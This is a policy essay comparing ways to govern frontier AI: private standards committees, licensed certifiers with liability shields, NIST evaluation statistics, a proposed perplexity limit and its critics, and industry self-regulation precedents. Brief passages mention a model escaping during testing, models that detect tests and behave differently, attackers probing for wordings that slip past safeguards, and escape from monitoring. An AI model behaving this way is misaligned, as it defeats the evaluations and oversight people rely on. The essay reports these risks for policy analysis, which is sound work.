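One remedy Mueller and Yoo suggest is to require consensus within each category of committee member, such as civil society or developers. Under the current rules, if civil society groups make up 15 per cent of a committee and most of them oppose a draft, the other 85 per cent can still approve it after making a genuine effort to resolve the objections. The change would prevent this, but it would also let developers, as a group, block any safety test they found too costly. Mueller and Yoo also want policymakers to consider paying for poorer groups to take part, which would need public money but not a testing institute.

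Mueller and Yoo acknowledge how far existing standards bodies fall short. ISO and IEC, which began the earliest international work on AI standards, admit participants only through national organisations, and their main management standard for AI costs 199 Swiss francs. Mueller and Yoo propose better institutional design. This departs from their own method, because it compares existing regulators with hypothetical, improved standards bodies.

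### Speed

Their third argument is that laws cannot keep up with AI. The European Union spent more than a year drafting its AI Act on the assumption that each system would have a particular use. Then ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything, reached 100 million users in two months, and legislators had to rework the draft.

Mueller and Yoo also criticise laws that decide which models need extra oversight by how much computation was used to train them. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. A California bill, SB 1047, would have used 10²⁶, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less training. Newer models also do more of their computation while answering questions, and a training threshold does not count it.

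These are good reasons not to write technical numbers into a statute, but they do not show that committees are fast. An IETF standard can take decades, and Mueller and Yoo admit that much of what slows regulators down, such as consultation, also makes a standards process fair. A committee also learns only what its members choose to tell it. Mueller and Yoo find it hard to imagine that companies could be surprised by their own advances, but companies can misjudge their own products, as OpenAI's engineers did when they thought attackers could not use two flaws in its agents.

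Setting standards quickly is also risky, as Mueller and Yoo illustrate with OSI, the over-planned rival to the internet's protocols. If engineers write a safety standard before they know what works, it may give only an illusion of safety, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Mueller and Yoo don't settle how to balance these risks. A testing institute could help, because it can try a method, publish provisional results and change the method before a committee makes it a standard. The British and American institutes took only a week to test Kimi K3.

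### Reach across borders

Mueller and Yoo point out that a national law usually stops at the border, while a company can build one product to an international standard and sell it in many countries. They accept that common international rules matter less for AI than they did for the internet, and that a treaty to harmonise national rules would arguably work better than private standards. But treaties are slow and governments disagree. Their example is the World Trade Organization's talks on digital trade, which broke down in 2023 when the United States withdrew its support.

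Another objection to private standards is that rival governments can influence them through their companies. When a candidate from the Chinese company Huawei stood for a leadership post in the main mobile telephone standards body, other Chinese companies' representatives were expected to bring back proof of how they had voted, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Mueller and Yoo suggest giving governments a formal advisory role, as ICANN does, so that they have less need for indirect pressure. That might help, but the .xxx affair showed that a government with other leverage will not always settle for giving advice. Governments also need technical staff to give good advice, and a safety institute could provide them.

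Voluntary standards can gain legal force abroad through World Trade Organization rules, according to Cihon, who studied AI standards at Oxford in 2019. Under these rules, member countries must use suitable international standards in their technical regulations. However, the rules cover products and the processes for making them, not basic research, and countries can depart from them for urgent reasons of safety or national security. The rules are therefore least useful for frontier models.

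### Ball's licensed certifiers

Ball gives government a larger part than Mueller and Yoo do. He worries that AI companies would capture a central regulator, and worries more that the professions AI threatens would do so. Lawyers or doctors could lobby a single agency to require that a licensed human check everything an AI system produces. Ball asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere accept one in regulation. He also expects agencies to be slow to use AI and short of money. He writes that the office that enforces American export controls on AI chips had support from both parties but had old computer systems and too little funding. The point about funding does apply to a testing institute, as the US center's $10 million allocation shows.

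Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies, which would compete for clients. Each would write its own safety standards, certify the developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain a legal shield. If a user misused a certified developer's model to injure or rob someone, the victim could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The shield would also not cover harm from a developer's own use of its model, for example if the model escaped during testing and began defrauding people.

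Ball defends the liability shield by comparing AI with the telephone. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent caller cannot sue the phone company. Ball thinks no company could afford to pay for every misuse of something as general as intelligence.

The commission would investigate certifiers and could revoke their licences, but could not make broad rules. Ball suggests that its members include the director of NIST or of the US AI Safety Institute, so his plan relies on government expertise. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model and also rejects purely private governance. Its *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* notes that FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, works under a federal regulator, and concludes that private governance "reached its limits quickly" where it stood alone.

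In the earlier example, liability for harm to others gave a firm a reason to test its model. Ball's shield would remove that liability when a user's misuse caused the harm. The certifier's audit would have to replace that liability, so the public's safety would depend on how strict the certifier was.

### When one certifier offers an easier test

Suppose a developer without a certificate expects to pay 10 a year in misuse claims. It can choose between two certifiers that charge the same fee, but one has a much easier test.

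| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claims avoided | 10 | 10 |
| Fee | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of passing the test | 5 | 1 |
| **Developer's net gain** | **4** | **8** |

Every developer in this position chooses the lenient certifier, so the strict one has to relax its test or close. The people whom misuse would harm have no say in the choice. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which faced pressure to be lenient because issuers of securities could shop around for a good rating.

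A certifier might use AI to find the same faults at a fifth of the cost, which is the kind of innovation Ball hopes for. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, whose work inspired his plan, proposed a way to separate such savings from those made by lax testing. The government would set the outcomes that private regulators must achieve, and the regulators would compete to sell their services, but not on how far they meet those public goals. Ball leaves numerical targets until more data on harms exist, and in the meantime the commission would find it hard to tell an efficient certifier from a lax one.

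Ball's safeguard against lax certifiers is collective punishment. If one company's model causes a major harm after poor oversight by its certifier, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and the certifier's other clients then lose their liability shield too. Ball expects this to make companies avoid certifiers they know to be lax.

In the example, losing the shield for a year would cost a developer 10, while choosing the lenient certifier saves it 4. The lenient certifier would therefore still be the better choice unless the chance of revocation was above 40 per cent. If the commission acts only after a major harm, the chance in any one year might be closer to 1 per cent, and revocation would have to cost the developer more than 400 to change its choice. The commission might also hesitate to punish a certifier that most of the industry used, since this would expose all those companies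 to lawsuits at once. Developers could then feel safer with the most popular certifier, however lax it was.

The commission could make revocation more likely by checking the certifiers' work, for instance by retesting some models they had approved. Like a safety institute, it would need access to those models and staff who could test them.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which private regulators choose how much to invest in detecting unsafe development. In the default case, a high-quality regulator loses 1 unit for each company it oversees, while a low-quality one detects nothing and breaks even. Without government help, regulators therefore choose to be low-quality. A flat government payment does not change this, because both kinds receive it. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails, because companies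 that know they face a high-quality regulator behave safely, so the regulator earns no bounties.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator except those that miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. If the government spots every such failure, a payment of more than 1 makes good regulation worthwhile. If it spots only half of them, a poor regulator keeps half its payments on average, so the payment has to be more than 2. Bova and colleagues find that such a market balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does, which supports Ball. But this result is theoretical and requires a government that can monitor AI companies well.

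AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous model would have to pay the claims, so it would have a better incentive to assess models carefully. But this approach cannot be combined with Ball's shield, which would remove many of those claims, and it works poorly for disasters larger than the insurer can cover. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five certifiers, which will soon test some of these ideas. A California bill that offered certified developers civil immunity, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), has failed.

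### Research that no customer sees

Cihon identified another weakness of private standards in 2019. Companies need outside pressure to adopt standards that mainly protect people outside the company, as with the safety test in the earlier example.

He found that such standards can still spread. By 2017 organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, even though certification could cost over $100,000 per site. This is probably the best evidence that businesses will pay for a voluntary standard that protects outsiders. But organisations sought certification partly to improve their reputation with environmental regulators, so the standard's success depended partly on public bodies with legal powers.

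Cihon warned that commercial pressure to adopt standards weakens the further a practice is from any sale. A car maker can demand a certificate from its suppliers, and a government can demand one for imports, but an experiment inside an AI laboratory has no buyer to demand one. He thought a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to emerge without a concerted effort by researchers. At the time, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that fed into ISO and IEC's work, and no leading AI organisation sat on the British one.

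ISO and IEC have since published dozens of AI standards, by Mueller and Yoo's count, though most concern management and terminology. Leading developers have also formed the Frontier Model Forum to identify good safety practices and share information. Meanwhile, internal research has become risky enough that American agencies have published guidance on control incidents.

Ball's plan partly answers Cihon's warning. He wants oversight to cover whole companies instead of individual models, so an auditor could examine research practices and models that a company uses only internally. The legal shield would give the company a reason to let the auditor in. But the shield covers only misuse by customers, so a company that kept its most powerful model to itself would gain little from joining.

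## Are AI safety standards precise enough to govern by?

Ball's private certifiers and a government inspector would both need something definite to check a model against. Companies can now find plenty of published advice on managing AI and some on testing it, but nobody has published a widely accepted limit on how dangerous a model may be.

### A well-run company can release a dangerous model

ISO and IEC published their management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. A company that wants a certificate must write an AI policy, name the people responsible for it, and assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people and society. It must also choose measures against those risks, keep records, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can omit any control if it justifies leaving it out. The company also decides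 which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept.

Suppose a developer lists hacking among the possible misuses of its model. Its engineers build and test a filter, a committee rates the remaining risk as acceptable, and a director signs the form. An auditor who finds all this in order can issue the certificate. Because the developer set the criterion itself, it could pass whether the filter stops 99 attacks in 100 or only 60. The auditor would object if the developer had skipped its own test or ignored the result, but certification doesn't catch a lax criterion that is applied carefully.

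NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers similar topics but offers no certificate. It sorts the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" means working out where a system will be used and whom it might hurt. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, which makes sense because both a hospital and a video game maker might use the framework. A companion document from 2024 lists 12 risks of generative AI, including help with weapons, and suggests about 200 actions.

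These documents make somebody responsible and leave records that an investigator could use after an accident, but it is hard to tell whether they reduce harm. In a 2026 report, NIST sketches a way to find out by tracing a standard from the work that goes into it to its outputs (such as certificates), its outcomes (such as fewer successful attacks) and its final goals. AI standards often lack clear metrics for any of these, according to GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*.

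### What NIST asks an evaluator to do

NIST's evaluation guidelines deal with the model itself.

| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| AI 800-2 (draft) | Choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results |
| AI 800-4 | Practices and problems in monitoring AI after release |
| SP 2400-801 (draft) | Measuring how much a model helps its user |
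| AI 200-2 (draft) | A four-stage method for building one's own evaluation |

AI safety standards cover how to measure danger, but not how much of it to accept. They also leave evaluators a lot of freedom. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes AI 200-2 as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. That flexibility is sensible for a company choosing software, but it makes two companies' results harder to compare. NIST has also drafted an outline for a formal standard on AI testing. NIST's *Outline* puts specific test methods in an appendix, partly because some are not mature.

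AI 800-3 is a good example of precise guidance. NIST acknowledges that many evaluators do not state exactly what they measured. An evaluator who follows AI 800-3 has to choose between two quantities. Executive Gov describes them as benchmark accuracy, which is the model's score on a fixed list of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is the score it would get across a wider population of similar questions.

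Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions ten times each, and the model gets the same 70 right and the same 30 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 70 per cent, with almost no uncertainty. For generalized accuracy, though, the evaluator has a sample of only 100 questions, so the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give a margin of about 3 points, which is wrong for both quantities.

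The evaluator then specifies a statistical model of how the answers arise, called a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, similar to the item response theory that the US center used on GLM-5.2, the odds of a correct answer depend on the gap between ability and difficulty. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from the wider population, estimates all the parameters together, and reports the result with its margin of error.

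NIST tested the approach in simulations and on 22 leading language models with three popular benchmarks. It found that the method can estimate generalized accuracy correctly and measure uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. Evaluators can also use the difficulty estimates to find questions that strong models unexpectedly fail, since the answer key may be wrong. About 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, once a standard exam for language models, contain errors, according to Understanding AI. A model that answered every question correctly could therefore fail a rule requiring a score of 95 per cent on MMLU.

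All this makes a score more trustworthy, but the "wider population" still consists of test questions. A precise estimate of how well a model answers questions about hacking is weak evidence of whether it could break into a hospital's network.

### Five parts of a testable standard

A usable safety standard needs a defined harm, a threshold, a test, a required level of confidence and a rule for retesting. The table applies these, with invented numbers, to the earlier example of a rule that a model must not materially help a novice attack computer networks.

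| Part | Under ISO/IEC 42001 | In a testable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | The company lists its own risks | A novice takes full control of a specified practice network |
| Threshold | The company sets its own criteria | Success rate less than 5 points higher with the model than with search tools alone |
| Test | The company chooses | Two groups of novices get the same network and the same two days |
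| Level of confidence | None set | 95% confidence that the true difference is below 5 points |
| Retesting | Regular audits of the company | After each new version, and whenever testers find a better way to use the model |

Some developers have already defined harms in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use weapons of mass destruction, which a developer would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards. This threshold is qualitative, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

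The required level of confidence makes the test large. Suppose the model gives novices no help, and one in ten succeeds with or without it. An evaluator would still need about 450 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the difference in success rates is below 5 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, this harmless model would fail the test roughly four times in five. A committee could reduce the number of people needed by requiring less confidence, but dangerous models would then pass by chance more often.

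### Three hundred clean trials

Evaluators can run many more trials when the tests are automated. Suppose software sends a model 300 independent harmful requests and the model refuses them all. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

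(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure gives a rough estimate of this upper limit.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
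| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the evaluator needs about 47,000 trials to show the same thing. The test is also hard for developers to pass. A model that fails exactly once in 10,000 requests has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would have to fail only about once in 285,000 requests.

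The trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator sends 30 requests ten times each, and the model's response depends mostly on the wording, the 300 trials provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. The bound is then close to 10 per cent, even though the evaluator can truthfully report 300 refusals.

These calculations assume that the test requests are a fair sample of those the model will receive. That may be reasonable for ordinary customers, but attackers search for requests that get past the safeguards. If one wording in 10,000 gets through, an attacker whose software tries 30,000 random wordings has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The attacker can then reuse and share it, and it will work almost every time for anyone who copies it until the developer blocks it. A standard could instead require the model to withstand a set number of hours of attack by a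 team of experts. That would better reflect the real danger, but the result would depend heavily on which experts the evaluator hired.

A model that detects it is being tested may also behave differently than in ordinary use, and repeating the same kind of test cannot correct for that.

### Rules that wait for measurements

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. Developers would have to evaluate severe risks and hire outside auditors every year, and the US center would test models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on measurements that do not exist.

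There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. Khan adds that even tests of whether AI can help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons are unsettled. OpenAI proposes that the center develop the methods later, together with the companies it would evaluate. The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all use the term. Khan compares this with a 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

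Her main fear is that Congress could cancel state AI laws in a day, while the methods for a federal replacement could take years to develop. In the meantime, neither the state laws nor the replacement would work.

Khan's objection is strongest for loss of control and self-improvement. For hacking, testers can already show clear differences between models. They mostly lack an agreed threshold, which a public authority could choose. There are also early candidates for the harder measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. One company's figures are far from an agreed method, but Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators into the company to monitor them.

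Khan thinks developers could soon publish comparable reports on their safety work, because templates already exist. She also suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch.

### OpenAI proposes a limit on perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers across the industry agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross these limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

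Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, they reward the model for solving problems and behaving well. Perplexity tests only what the model learned in pretraining.

A tester gives the pretrained model text it has not seen before. If the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 if *p* is 0.1. The average loss over the whole text is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely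 tokens.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" to appear between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's models would cross that range in about seven weeks at the new rate, or 11 months at the old one. A measurement error of 0.02 would be as wide as that whole range, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

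Perplexity has advantages as a measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks stop being useful within years or even months because the best models reach the top score. Perplexity has lasted much longer. Because it measures what the training achieved, it also registers improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power does not. Retesting follows a simple rule, which is to measure every newly pretrained model.

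However, it does not define a harm. Pachocki says he does not know which capabilities will appear in the range he names, and that developers may not be testing for them today.

A log-perplexity limit could also treat equally good models differently, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, with a total loss of 700 each. If one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56. If companies had to stop when their models fall below 0.68, only the second would have to stop. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would hit Anthropic first. A tester can remove most of this effect by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis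 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the companies. But Pachocki did not name anyone to run the test or settle disputes.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. The main one is that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures behind this objection. The scores in the table come from an index of overall capability.

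| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz makes a similar point with OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025.

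Anthropic has a commercial reason to dislike a limit that might stop it first. But this objection is based on OpenAI's models, so it doesn't depend on how Anthropic counts tokens.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues agree, and conclude that the companies would have to either act in good faith or have competent auditors who could read the training code and data. They expect auditors to notice flagrant cheating, though what counts as cheating may sometimes be unclear.

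Finally, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网科技, has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, companies could obey the limit and still make their models more dangerous.

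Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. On that evidence, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit made them put all their effort into the later stages of training.

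Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry that companies would store up better training methods during the pause and then advance rapidly when it ended. But they think a flawed limit would at least give the industry a standard to amend.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about but harder to measure, and Khan found no agreed method for the last of them. Developers can measure perplexity to two decimal places, but it is only loosely connected to harm. For now, a committee has to choose between precision and relevance to harm.

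### Alarms and certificates

Weak measurement is a bigger problem for a pass mark than for an investigation. One success is enough to show that a model can do something. When Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, the British and American institutes had good reason to warn people and didn't need a threshold to do so. Showing that a model will almost never do something can take 30,000 trials, and even then the results are little guide to what would happen with a determined attacker.

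A safety institute can therefore give useful warnings using methods too imprecise to certify a model as safe. Its assurances that a model is safe deserve no more trust than a private certifier's, because the same statistics apply to both. A law that fines companies for releasing dangerous models needs a threshold as exact as a private standard's, so poor measurement is not a reason to replace standards committees with regulators.

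An institute can also change a misleading test faster than a committee can. But a written method lets outsiders repeat a test and lets developers know in advance what it will involve, which isn't possible if an institute keeps changing unpublished tests. Governments have begun to write down what they agree on. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a list of key practices and open questions published by a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

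A committee could already write a good reporting standard, which would not need an agreed threshold. Each developer would publish the harm it tested for, the exact version of the model, the number of independent trials and failures, and the hours that expert attackers spent. A buyer, insurer or institute could then calculate its own upper limit on the failure rate. A company that now reports "no failures found" would have to add, for example, that it ran 300 trials, and readers could see that the true failure rate might be as high as 1 per cent.

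## Do companies follow voluntary safety standards?

A reporting standard helps only if developers follow it. AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023, so their record is short. Chemical makers, power companies and electrical goods manufacturers have had voluntary safety standards for much longer.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Nash compared the environmental codes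 of US trade associations and found that such codes appear only in industries that people distrust or regard as inherently unsafe.

The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Companies had to pursue the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but each chose its own target, and a programme to save office paper could have met this requirement. Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it expelled nobody for falling short.

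King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care code reduced pollution, using the toxic emissions reports that factories must file. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms took part in the code in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These firms owned roughly a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that companies must report to the government. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted got a positive score, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

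Companies that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to join. Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 a year less than those of comparable non-members, a small gap compared with the standard deviation of the yearly changes, which was about 0.4. The difference is easier to see in total emissions, where the non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 and the members' rose by about 2.

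Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier at the start and left them less room to improve. To allow for lasting differences of this kind, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. Members still did slightly worse, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This check is fairly weak because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during those years. The code may also have prevented accidents, which emissions data do not cover, or put pressure on non-members to improve. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

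The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the Responsible Care code gave poor performers little reason to change. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A dirty company could gain by joining, because membership made it look like its cleaner rivals. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care in Australia.

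Nuclear power companies have a better record. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to a detailed study that King and Lenox cite, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It twice showed its findings about members to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing, a change that Basta called remarkable in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*.

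### The power grid before and after 2005

American power companies' grids are connected, so a company that neglects its lines can cause blackouts for other companies' customers. After a large blackout in 1965, the industry set up a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary standards for preventing another.

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had failed to trim. Its alarm software had stopped working, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread and left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. A joint investigation by the two governments found that FirstEnergy had broken several of the North American Electric Reliability Council's standards, but the council had no power to fine it.

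The investigators recommended mandatory standards, which NERC had wanted for years, and Congress provided for them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC still writes the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves each one or sends it back, and can order NERC to address a particular problem, but it can't write a standard itself. NERC and its regional partners audit power companies and impose penalties. FERC can review those penalties and bring its own cases. The law originally allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The first 83 binding standards took effect in 2007.

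After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas and nearby states in 2011, NERC issued guidance on preparing power plants for cold weather. The guidance remained voluntary, and many plants did not prepare properly. In February 2021 another freeze cut off electricity to millions of Texans, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards six months later.

Christopher Covino of the policy institute CEPA proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers, in which an industry body would write and enforce standards under government oversight. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum and the companies' existing commitments could be a starting point. He accepts that the overseer would need technical expertise and that the grid's system took decades to develop. The incentives also differ, because many power companies are regulated monopolies that can pass the cost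 of a safety rule on to their customers, whereas an AI developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival.

### Why manufacturers wanted the UL label

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) shows that private standards can work well without a legal mandate. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago in 1893 to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair for fire insurers. The next year he used insurers' money to open a testing laboratory in the city, which grew into UL. It wrote safety standards, tested samples of products, and let manufacturers put its label on products that passed. Its inspectors visited factories unannounced to check that the goods being produced matched the samples.

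Electricity was new, and bad wiring caused fires. Insurers had to pay for fires in insured buildings whether or not the manufacturer was to blame. They could charge more for a building with untested equipment or refuse to cover it, so building owners asked suppliers for the UL label, and shops came to want it too. For most of the twentieth century UL had few rivals, so manufacturers could not easily find a more lenient laboratory.

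The law eventually helped. Many cities and states adopted electrical codes that favour or require certified equipment, and federal safety rules require it for many workplace uses. But UL had built its reputation before most of these rules existed.

A similar system could work for AI agents that businesses use themselves. An insurer that covers a company against data loss could require it to use a certified agent, just as a fire insurer could require certified wiring. The system would do less to prevent hacking, because a hospital's insurer can set conditions for the hospital but has no influence over which model an attacker chooses. Wiring was also easier for UL to test than AI agents are, because a laboratory can load a wire with current and see whether it overheats.

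### How AI companies scored on their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish reports on what their models can do.

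*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which it divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The evidence came from material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 76 per cent of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

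The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent. Scores varied just as widely between promises.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
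| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every category of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described its model's capabilities, which it would have wanted to advertise anyway. On the security of model weights the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

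A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and they had not agreed to disclose their compliance, apart from promising to publish reports. Some scores are also too generous. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that generate either, and most of that half got full marks automatically. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before 2023. King and Lenox had emissions data to test this, but nothing comparable exists for AI safety.

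In Wang and colleagues' study, which measured disclosure rather than safety, members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies averaged 41 per cent. This looks like the reverse of Responsible Care, whose members polluted more than average, but the reason may only be that large developers publish more.

Wang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the year since signing. Six replied, and the magazine found progress on testing and watermarking but less evidence that companies were sharing information or making it easier for outsiders to report problems.

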